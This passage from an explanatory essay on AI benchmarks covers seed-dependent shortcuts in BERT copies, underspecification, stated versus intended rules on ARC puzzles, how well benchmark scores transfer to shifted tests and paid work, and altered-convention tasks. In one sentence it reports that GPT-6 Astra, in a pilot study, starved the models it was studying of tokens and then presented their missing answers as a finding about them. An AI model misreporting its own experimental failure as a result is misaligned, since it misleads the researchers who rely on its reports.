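The team then gave the copies HANS, a test set designed to catch three shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer that the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first. In five kinds of HANS item, the words overlap but the second sentence doesn't follow:

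| Kind of sentence | First sentence | Does not follow | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
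| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On items that swapped the subject and object, the copies scored between 0.0 and 66.2 per cent, where guessing would have scored 50. Every copy scored at least 93 per cent on items where the two sentences share words and the second follows from the first.

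The variation was mostly confined to the first four kinds of sentence. On items designed to catch the other two shortcuts, no copy scored above 24 per cent overall. Even on swapped subjects and objects, the best copy was only modestly better than guessing. So no copy had mastered English grammar, but the copies relied on a shortcut to very different degrees, and their ordinary scores barely reflected that difference.

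#### Did the copies differ inside?

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied the same 100 copies in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. Taking two at a time, they moved in small steps from one copy's parameters to the other's, measuring the loss on ordinary MNLI items along the way. The loss stays low if the two copies lie in the same valley of good solutions, and rises and falls again if a ridge separates them. The copies fell into two groups separated by such ridges, the smaller containing 12.

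The copies in the smaller group behaved as if word order did not matter. Those in the larger group took account of sentence structure but tended to use another shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it. By that rule, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply that the artist slept. On the items where word overlap misleads, the larger group averaged 30.1 per cent and the smaller group 9.6 per cent.

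The two groups' ordinary scores also differed slightly, averaging 84.4 per cent in the larger group and 83.9 in the smaller. That half-point gap is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger group, so the ordinary test did weakly reflect the difference between the groups. It would have been hard to notice from the score of one copy.

Ordinary scores matched more closely in a task where 48 copies of BERT judged whether English sentences were acceptable. One copy, which had found an unusual solution, scored 0.600 on the ordinary test, where 1 is perfect, against an average of 0.601 for the others. On sentences from a different set of linguistics papers, it scored 0.576 and beat every other copy, against their average of 0.537. This is only one copy, but it also shows that an unusual solution can be the better one.

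Longer training doesn't necessarily make copies more alike. Juneja and colleagues followed copies as they trained on a third task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Some copies near the border between the two groups moved towards the larger one, but those well inside either group became more firmly part of it.

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) found where the MNLI copies differed by joining the early layers of one to the later layers of another. They used the ten best and the ten worst copies on the word-overlap items. Joining two copies from the same group hardly affected accuracy on ordinary items, wherever they were joined. Joining one of the best to one of the worst reduced accuracy substantially when the join was more than three-quarters of the way through the network.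 The early layers were interchangeable, which is less surprising because all the copies started from the same BERT.

#### When does the random seed choose the rule?

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this phenomenon and looked for other examples of it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. A procedure that checks only ordinary performance has no way to favour the solution its designers wanted, so an arbitrary choice such as the random seed can determine which one they get.

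D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar kind of failure, in which a shortcut improves the ordinary score. They cite a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink helped to predict the diagnosis in the training images, so training for the best ordinary score will tend to produce a model that uses it, whatever the random seed. Underspecification shows up as disagreement among models that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the seed.

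They looked for such disagreement by retraining systems with different random seeds and giving them stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe a particular aspect of behaviour. They found it in every application they examined, including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Developers may be able to correct it without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs, because a better model can already be among those that score equally well.

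The BERT results seem to show both patterns. Accuracy on swapped subjects and objects varied widely with the random seed, but it hardly varied on passives, where all 100 copies failed. Comparing retrained copies can therefore show that several rules are compatible with the same score, but not detect a shortcut that every copy shares.

### What about larger models?

The version of BERT in these experiments has about 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. More recently, *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) studied repeated training in models up to somewhat larger sizes. It compared 50 language models whose initial training was run separately from start to finish, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent overall, though a few runs were outliers. McCoy, Min and Linzen had conjectured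 that repeating BERT's initial training as well would make the copies vary even more. The consistency of these 50 runs doesn't support that conjecture, but it doesn't refute it either, since copies can develop in similar ways and still disagree on sentences like those in HANS.

Other studies have found that ordinary scores themselves depend on the seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models with five seeds on two standard collections of language tasks. On the most variable task, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points (a variance of 18.2). *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a similar check in which only the seed changed between runs. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, the expected error from the choice of items alone was about 3.4 points either way, and the variation between runs was roughly twice as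 large.

This problem differs from the one in the BERT experiment, where the models had similar ordinary scores but behaved differently elsewhere. If ordinary scores vary this much, a one-point difference between two training methods may not even show which is better on the benchmark. The variation doesn't show whether large models with equal scores use different rules. Asking large models what rule they used gives more direct evidence on that question.

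### Right answers and stated rules

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a benchmark of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In late 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88 per cent on ARC. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that do well on such puzzles have grasped the ideas behind them.

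They used ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They gave these to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as arrays of digits, each standing for a colour, and asked for both the finished grid and the rule in words. People had solved the same puzzles as pictures in an earlier study. With medium reasoning effort and programming tools, o3 got 75.6 per cent of the grids right, compared with 73 per cent for people.

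The team sorted the rules by hand into three classes. An intended rule captures the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the examples but relies on a different idea, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. When the final grid was right, the rule was the intended one 73 per cent of the time for o3, 72 per cent for Gemini, 80 per cent for Claude and 91 per cent for people.

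In one puzzle the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the digits, which stood for colours, that appeared least often, sort them and take the second smallest. In a made-up row that reads 2, 5, 8, both rules give 5. If the row reads 2, 8, 5 instead, the intended rule gives 8 but Claude's still gives 5. Claude's answer to the actual puzzle was right, so a benchmark that scores only the output grid would have given it full marks.

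#### How solid is the gap between models and people?

About 19 per cent of the people's correct grids came with no rule or with one too unclear to classify, and the figure of 91 per cent leaves these out. If they all count as failures, it drops to 74 per cent, about the same as for o3 and Gemini. The true figure is probably higher than 74 per cent, but the gap between people and these models is less certain than it first appears.

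People also saw colours, while the models saw digits, which have an order and can be odd or even. Perhaps people given digits would use some of the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. Their main point is about what a high score proves, and it doesn't depend on people doing better than the models. If a model gives an unintended rule with a quarter of its right answers, a right answer is weaker evidence that it used the intended rule.

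With images, by contrast, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. For o3, the figures were 40 per cent and 29 per cent. All three produced far fewer correct grids from images, partly because poor vision often led them to misjudge the size of a grid or the position of an object.

#### Is the stated rule the rule that the model used?

A model might solve a puzzle in one way and describe another. To check, Beger and colleagues compared each stated rule with the grid the model produced. In every setting they examined, the rule matched the grid in more than 90 per cent of cases, including cases where the grid was wrong.

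This check is fairly weak for right answers, because several rules can lead to the same grid. A model that used the "second smallest" rule on the row 2, 5, 8 could have said it took the middle colour, and its answer would still have matched. Wrong answers give stronger evidence, because if a model states an odd rule and then produces exactly the wrong grid that rule implies, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Melanie Mitchell, a member of the team, writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that stated rules are only a first approximation to the reason for an answer.

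The rules also changed between attempts. The team gave 48 of the puzzles to each model three times. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but a model's rule fell into the same class on all three attempts in only 54 to 56 per cent of cases. Even one model's score may therefore come from more than one mechanism. At least in what it writes, the same model may use the intended rule on one attempt and a shortcut on the next.

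#### One rule, five uses

Newer models raise similar doubts. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested five models from early 2026 on 400 ARC puzzles, adding five tasks per puzzle that depend on the same rule. The models had to write the rule as a program, tell valid examples from invalid ones, make up a new example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

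Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored similarly on the ordinary version of the puzzles, but Gemini completed all five extra tasks on 58 per cent of the puzzles and Claude on only 38 per cent. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score of the five models, 63 per cent, but did about as well as Claude on the extra tasks.

Models with equal scores clearly differed in what they could do with a rule. They may also have solved the original puzzles differently, but that is harder to tell. Writing a program and repairing a grid each require additional skills, so a model could find the intended rule every time and still be worse at one of these tasks. Models sometimes wrote a correct program for a rule and then gave answers to other tasks that contradicted it. Each task came in a fresh session, so the model couldn't refer to its program, but the contradictions are still a reason not to assume that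 a model used the rule it stated correctly for all its answers.

Another way to check whether a model has found a puzzle's rule is to test it on several grids that follow the same rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid on 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23 per cent. With a single test grid per puzzle, many of its partial successes would have looked the same as full ones.

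The model may have had the right rule for more than the 23 per cent of puzzles it completed, since a solver that always knows the rule but slips on one grid in ten would get all ten right only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). If every grid had been an independent trial with a 63 per cent chance of success, the model would have completed only about 1 per cent of the puzzles. It therefore seems to have applied a reliable rule to some puzzles and something less reliable to others.

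### How widely do mechanisms vary in practice?

Infinitely many rules could produce the same score, but training is more likely to produce some than others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) gives the best measurement of how much accuracy on ordinary inputs varies between training runs. Jordan trained the same image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set. Nearly all of this difference was luck with the particular test images, since runs that did well on half of them did almost no better than average on the other half. Jordan estimates that the variance in true accuracy was about 20 times smaller than the variance in test scores. There were real differences between runs when the test images came from a different distribution, the same pattern McCoy, Min and Linzen found with BERT.

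The solutions also seem to come in clusters. Juneja and colleagues found two main groups among 100 copies of BERT, though the copies within each group differed in degree. The clusters can be very uneven in size. McCoy, Min and Linzen report that Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 small networks on a task that required them to combine lookup tables in new ways. Most failed, but a few did well. Anyone who trained only a handful would probably have concluded that the design could not learn the task.

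McCoy, Min and Linzen contrast their copies, which diverged despite seeing exactly the same sentences, with children, who hear very different sentences and still end up with much the same grammar. To reduce this divergence, the researchers suggest using models with stronger inductive biases, or training sets that cover more kinds of sentence so that fewer wrong rules fit.

Mondorf and colleagues have some evidence for the second remedy. They trained a small network from scratch with three examples of each of their puzzles, and it solved all ten test grids for 2 per cent of the puzzles. When they trained it again with 24 examples of each, the figure rose to 58 per cent, well above the best of the large models, which had seen only three. As with the pigeons that trained on more pictures, fewer rules could fit all the examples by coincidence.

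Copies of a model can agree closely without having learned the right rule. No copy of BERT scored above 4 per cent on the passive sentences, and the copies agreed more closely on these than on any of the other four kinds of sentence in which word overlap misleads.

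## How well do ordinary benchmark scores predict performance elsewhere?

Someone who wants to use one of the 100 copies of BERT may care only about how often it will be right on the sentences they plan to give it, and not about which rule it learned. In that case, there is a good argument for testing it on ordinary sentences.

In the 1940s and 1950s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik complained that psychologists took care to test a fair sample of people but put them in only a few contrived situations, then drew conclusions about perception in general. Brunswik proposed representative design, which samples situations as well as people. To learn how well a subject copes with an environment, the experimenter draws test situations from that environment, so that each kind is as common in the test as it is outside.

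In Brunswik's 1944 study, an experimenter stopped a student at irregular intervals over several weeks and asked the student to estimate the size of whatever they happened to be looking at. The estimates matched the true sizes almost perfectly, even though an object casts a smaller image on the eye the further away it is. Experimenters can easily make people misjudge size in a laboratory, for example by hiding the cues to distance. Such illusions can reveal how vision works, but a test consisting only of illusions would badly overstate how often vision fails in everyday life.

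By this standard, a benchmark should give no weight to inputs that no user will ever send, and a kind of input that makes up a tenth of use should make up a tenth of the items. A random sample of last month's bills would be enough to test a program that adds up bills in a shop. A general-purpose language model is harder to test this way, because people use it for things that no benchmark covers and find new uses as it improves. The usefulness of its benchmark scores therefore depends on how well they predict performance on other inputs.

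### More than 3,000 classifiers

The best evidence that scores do carry over comes from image recognition. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and scored each on an ordinary test, drawn from its training distribution, and on a shifted one. Some of their results were:

| Ordinary test | Shifted test | Models | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | A new set collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
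| CIFAR-10 | Photographs from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | A new set collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Photographs from cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

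R² is the share of the variation in shifted scores that a straight-line fit on ordinary scores accounts for. Nine of the ten pairs of tests that Miller and colleagues tabulate had an R² of 0.94 or more. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

The lines are straight only on a scale that stretches out differences near 0 and 100 per cent. The function that does this, the probit or Φ⁻¹, converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why the lines appear. Each image is a point in a space of d dimensions, and two classes of image form two round clouds. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α, nudges them in a random direction and multiplies their spread by γ. For any classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary, chosen without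 knowledge of the nudge,

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

In a space with a large number of dimensions, d, a random nudge is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the direction the classifier relies on, so its effect shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If α/γ is 0.7, a model that scores 95 per cent on the ordinary test gets about 87.5 per cent on the shifted one, and a model that scores 90 per cent gets about 81.5. Both lose accuracy, but their ranking stays the same. Predicting how much accuracy a model will lose requires testing at least a few models on the shifted data to find the line that relates the two scores.

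### When a higher score predicts a worse result

Miller and colleagues also found shifts in the test data that weakened the linear relationship between models' scores on the original and shifted data. When they added random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs, R² fell to 0.44. Their theory suggested that this happened because the noise varied differently from the photographs. When they shaped the noise to vary as the photographs do, R² rose to 0.93.

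Ordinary test scores were a worse predictor on Camelyon17, a medical dataset in which models must detect tumours in patches of tissue. The shifted test uses slides from a hospital absent from the training data, which stains and scans them differently. Among models that scored 95 per cent on the ordinary test, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, to 95 per cent.

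Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) examined Camelyon17 more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. (ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution.) They started from ten trained networks and retrained the last layer of each with ten seeds, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that scored higher on the ordinary test tended to score lower on data from the new hospital. The differences in ordinary accuracy were small, so they trained thousands more versions with a method that pushes models to rely on different features, and the inverse relation became obvious. They also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets without using that method.

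A model that scores higher than another on an ordinary test can score lower elsewhere. Suppose that 95 per cent of the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass and 95 per cent of the camels stand on sand, an example adapted from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*. If the training and test photographs both have these proportions, a classifier that uses only the ground gets 95 per cent on the test. One that uses only the animal might get 90. In a zoo where either animal may stand on concrete or grass, the first can only guess, while the second still gets 90. Fog would not have this effect, because it makes both the animal and the ground harder to see but leaves most cows on grass and most camels on sand. Teney and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple linear model. If a feature's relation to the answer changes enough between the two settings,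 adding that feature improves the model's ordinary score and worsens its score elsewhere.

Mislabelled data can have a similar effect. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can make the correlation negative. To fit a wrong label, a model has to use some accidental detail of the example, and such details can mislead it in a new setting.

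Miller and colleagues may have found that ordinary scores so often predicted scores on shifted tests because harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue instead that many shifted tests leave out the changes that would make shortcuts harmful. For example, they include cows in fog but not cows on sand, where a model that relies on grass to recognise cows would do badly. Teney and colleagues add that earlier studies often kept only models trained for a fixed time or chosen for their ordinary scores, and plotted them all together. When Teney and colleagues did the same with their own models, they no longer found that higher ordinary scores went with lower shifted scores.

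Models with higher ordinary scores can do better on a shifted test overall while doing worse on a large part of it. Suppose one model has a higher ordinary score than another, and scores 84 rather than 70 per cent on half of the shifted test but 54 rather than 60 per cent on the other half. Its average is still higher, at 69 rather than 65 per cent. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used shifted tests for subsets in which higher ordinary accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. Some of the subsets they found made up more than half of the test. A search like this will find a few such subsets by chance, but the images within these subsets had something recognisable in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

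The relation can also depend on how the score is calculated. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) tracks a model's accuracy and perplexity during training. Perplexity is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. On ordinary data, the two agreed closely (r = −0.94, negative because lower perplexity is better). On shifted data, the version of the model with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities. The paper attributes this to the model's growing confidence, because near-certainty in a wrong answer raises perplexity sharply, even if the model makes few mistakes.

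Whether higher ordinary scores still mean higher scores in a new setting therefore depends mostly on whether the cues that help models on the ordinary test still indicate the right answers there. Nobody can tell this from the ordinary scores. Teney and colleagues do not claim to know how often the relation reverses, and Miller and colleagues' results are strong evidence that it doesn't for many everyday shifts.

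### One number for many benchmarks

A language model trains on so much text that it is hard to say what would count as a shift away from it. Researchers can instead ask whether models that do well on one benchmark do well on the rest. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single dimension accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in publicly available models' scores on a set of standard benchmarks. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, did a similar analysis of newer models. A general dimension again explained the most variation. The second dimension separated models that were good at long tasks with tools but weaker at mathematics and vision, as Anthropic's Claude models tended to be, from models with the opposite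 profile.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts the general dimension to use. Ho, Denain and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score is

score = σ[s · (C − D)]

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Fitting all the values together makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests, and to estimate how a model would do on a benchmark it has not taken.

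C need not correspond to anything inside each model. Psychologists debated the same question about people a century ago. Charles Spearman observed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and inferred a general factor of intelligence. Godfrey Thomson replied that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on a different selection of many small, unrelated abilities. Suppose there are 100 such abilities and each test uses a random 50. Two tests will share about 25, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5, even though no ability is general. Language models' scores may also correlate because developers who use more computation and data tend to improve many separate skills at once.

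Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should drop the idea of an underlying intelligence. They note that models with higher scores on ARC, a set of visual puzzles, do not always do better on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. They would rather measure generality, which they treat as a model's expected success over a distribution of tasks, together with how its success falls as tasks get harder. Two models can have the same average success even though one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other fails on trivial ones. The mismatch between ARC and LMArena is weak evidence against a common factor, because two tests can disagree even when scores across dozens of tests share a strong one. Expected success also depends on which distribution of tasks is chosen, which is the problem Brunswik raised.

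A single overall score can also hide differences that matter to a buyer. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering.

#### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

A benchmark has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of the benchmarks had no clear or agreed definition of the ability being tested, and only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models. Choosing items because they are easy to obtain also weakens validity. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy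 to work with by hand. A high score on it is weak evidence of how well a model will handle harder numbers. The benchmark of 200 small sums has the same defect.

A benchmark can predict performance on other tasks without having construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. If a benchmark of "reasoning" actually measured how much text a model was trained on, it might still rank models correctly on other tasks, because models trained on more text are usually better at those too. It would stop predicting performance on those tasks once a developer found a way to increase the amount of training text without improving that performance, or the reverse.

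### Do benchmark scores predict paid work?

Mazeika and colleagues built the *Remote Labor Index* (2025) from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. Evaluators judge whether a client would find the AI agent's work at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, when models already scored highly on many academic benchmarks, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent.

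Part of this jump may come from marking each project as a whole, so that one missed requirement fails it. If a project has ten independent requirements and an agent meets each of them 69 per cent of the time, it will complete about 2.5 per cent of projects (0.69¹⁰). If it meets each one just under 92 per cent of the time, it will complete about 41 per cent. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how, as scores on short test items improve steadily, the share of projects completed can stay near zero and then rise sharply.

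Epoch AI's index did rank three leading models in the same order as their results on these paid projects, though three is a small sample. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and Anthropic reports that both scored about 21 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5.2, which scored nearly twice as high on the Remote Labor Index, then set a record of 174 on Epoch's index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

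Index scores carried over less well to work at Epoch AI itself. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks such as designing a chart or planning a research project, and marked the results by the standard they expect of employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were close on the index, each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. In November the group tested the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were roughly tied at the top of the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither met the standard for employees, and that Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable.

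Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance in real work. Benchmark makers prefer tasks that are easy to mark, and some developers train their models for the tests. The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so few tokens that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, and then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models.

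The October test had only 11 tasks, so a few unusual results could produce much of a 17-point gap. The group also removed a simple charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it. This makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but the average therefore understates how much of the original work the models can do.

Another sample of work gives a different winner. SemiAnalysis built its GDPx benchmark from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, biology and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite finding it weak at software engineering. The analysts chose fields where they expect advanced models to be most valuable and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. Epoch AI chose tasks that its own staff do. Both tests are more like real work than an exam is, but Brunswik's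 advice would be to sample from the work the buyer wants done, so a law firm and a research group will want different samples.

### Why a good forecast leaves the mechanism open

A correlation between models' scores in two settings reflects how the models differ from one another. If every model uses the same shortcut, the shortcut may lower all their scores in a new setting by a similar amount without weakening the correlation. A benchmark can therefore be excellent for ranking models and forecasting their progress but provide little evidence about how any one of them works.

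Miller and colleagues included nearest-neighbour classifiers, which store the training images and label a new one by finding the stored images most like it. These classifiers are the closest thing in image recognition to the adding program with the table. Yet they fell on the same line as convolutional networks, which learn visual features instead of storing the images. Nearest-neighbour classifiers score low on both tests, but so do networks trained on a small part of the data, so a low position on the line doesn't show which kind of model produced it.

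The forecast is also most reliable for models like those used to establish the line. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained models on CIFAR-10 without further training. These models lost less accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 photographs than the usual line predicted, and their results formed a separate line. A developer who changes how models learn may therefore need new evidence that the old benchmarks still predict what they used to. The relation may change because of how the models produce their answers, which the scores don't reveal.

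A correct forecast of a model's average accuracy may not help predict whether it will answer a particular question correctly. If irrelevant text in the prompt turns 50 answers out of 1,000 from right to wrong and another 50 from wrong to right, accuracy doesn't change. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) documents this pattern. The changes tended to be larger on questions where the model was less certain, but the correlation was weak (0.21, when measurement noise limited it to at most about 0.43), so a user could not easily have guessed which answers would flip.

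### What do people infer from a right answer?

Most people who decide what to use a model for have not studied its benchmark scores. They try it on a few questions and generalise. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, point out that a model's performance in use then depends partly on what its users expect. They write it as

performance in use = Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

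where t is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it does not, and h is the share of use that goes to question x. An ordinary benchmark fixes these shares in advance. In practice h depends on the model, because people give it the questions they think it can answer.

A model that is at least as good as another on every question can still do worse in use, because people decide what to ask it based on the answers they have seen. In the paper's example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn earlier. A user who tries the first model gives it only arithmetic, and it answers everything correctly. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem assumes that it can do single-variable problems too. If the user then gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds,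 it gets a third of them wrong.

Whether the second user is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The second model gave 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, while the first gave 100 right answers. The second model is twice as useful if wrong answers do no harm, but the first is better if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

To find out how people generalise from a language model's answers, Vafa and colleagues asked respondents how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. When it did, the changes were regular enough for a fine-tuned copy of BERT to predict them,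 and it predicted them better than larger and newer models did.

They then used these predictions to estimate how well different models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. Larger models did better when mistakes mattered little, but when mistakes mattered a lot, the largest models, including GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones, because a few good answers made people overconfident in them. These estimates rely on predicted beliefs, and the respondents saw single answers from unnamed models, whereas people who use one model every day have more chance to learn where it fails.

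There may be fewer obvious mistakes to learn from. After trying Claude Fable 5.2, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that its weak spots were no longer simple errors or made-up facts and had become harder to describe.

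## What happens when a familiar task is altered but its logic is kept?

Someone who has seen a model answer a question correctly does not have to guess how it would do on similar ones. They can change the question in a way that leaves the reasoning the same and ask again. Psychologists who study babies and animals often do this, and Mitchell recommends it for language models in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. The change is usually to the wording, to a convention or to the size of the problem, and the two adding programs show what each can reveal:

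- **Wording.** "What is 23 + 34?" can become a story about marbles. Both programs still receive 23 and 34, so both print 57, and their success doesn't show which one has the table. If a program did fail, its answer must depend on something that has nothing to do with addition.
- **Convention.** In base 9 there is no digit 9, and a column carries when it reaches nine, so 25 + 36 is 62. The table program prints 61, but so does a carrying program that always carries at ten. Failure here shows that a method is tied to the usual convention, not that it is a table.
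- **Size.** A sum of 100 or more tells the two programs apart. But the carrying program with the two-digit display fails on it as well, so failure at a larger size doesn't prove that the procedure is wrong.

### Arithmetic in base 9

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2 on 11 tasks with altered conventions. The tasks included adding two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, working with an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and judging whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places.

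A model could fail in base 9 just because it overlooked the instruction to use that base. The team therefore also asked easier questions whose answers depend on the base, such as which number comes after a given one (in base 9, 20 comes after 18). GPT-4 usually passed these checks.

The models beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the originals. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer. GPT-4 also did better on common ciphers than on rare ones. Putting up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed GPT-4's gap between base 10 and the other bases, but the gains levelled off before the gap closed.

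GPT-4's accuracy also fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases as the numbers grew from two digits to four. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign of memorisation, since looking up a stored answer is no harder for a long sum than for a short one. But there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and GPT-4 is very unlikely to have seen most of those sums. A well-practised procedure for base 10 would explain the result at least as well.

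The altered tasks may also be a little harder in themselves, because base 11 needs an extra digit symbol and sums in base 9 are sometimes longer. Wu and colleagues didn't test people, but they expect that people could manage base 9 with enough time. People would presumably be slower in base 9 too.

The study also gives some support to ordinary tests. Models that did better on an original task usually did better on the altered one, and GPT-4 did worse on the same versions of a task under both conventions. Wu and colleagues conclude that ordinary scores are still useful and that a model can reason and recite at the same time. There were exceptions, such as working out positions from compass directions, where GPT-4 did best but also lost the most accuracy when the directions changed.

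### The scrambled alphabet

If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? Most people say *ijkm*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 university students on most types of puzzle like this. They concluded that the ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model.

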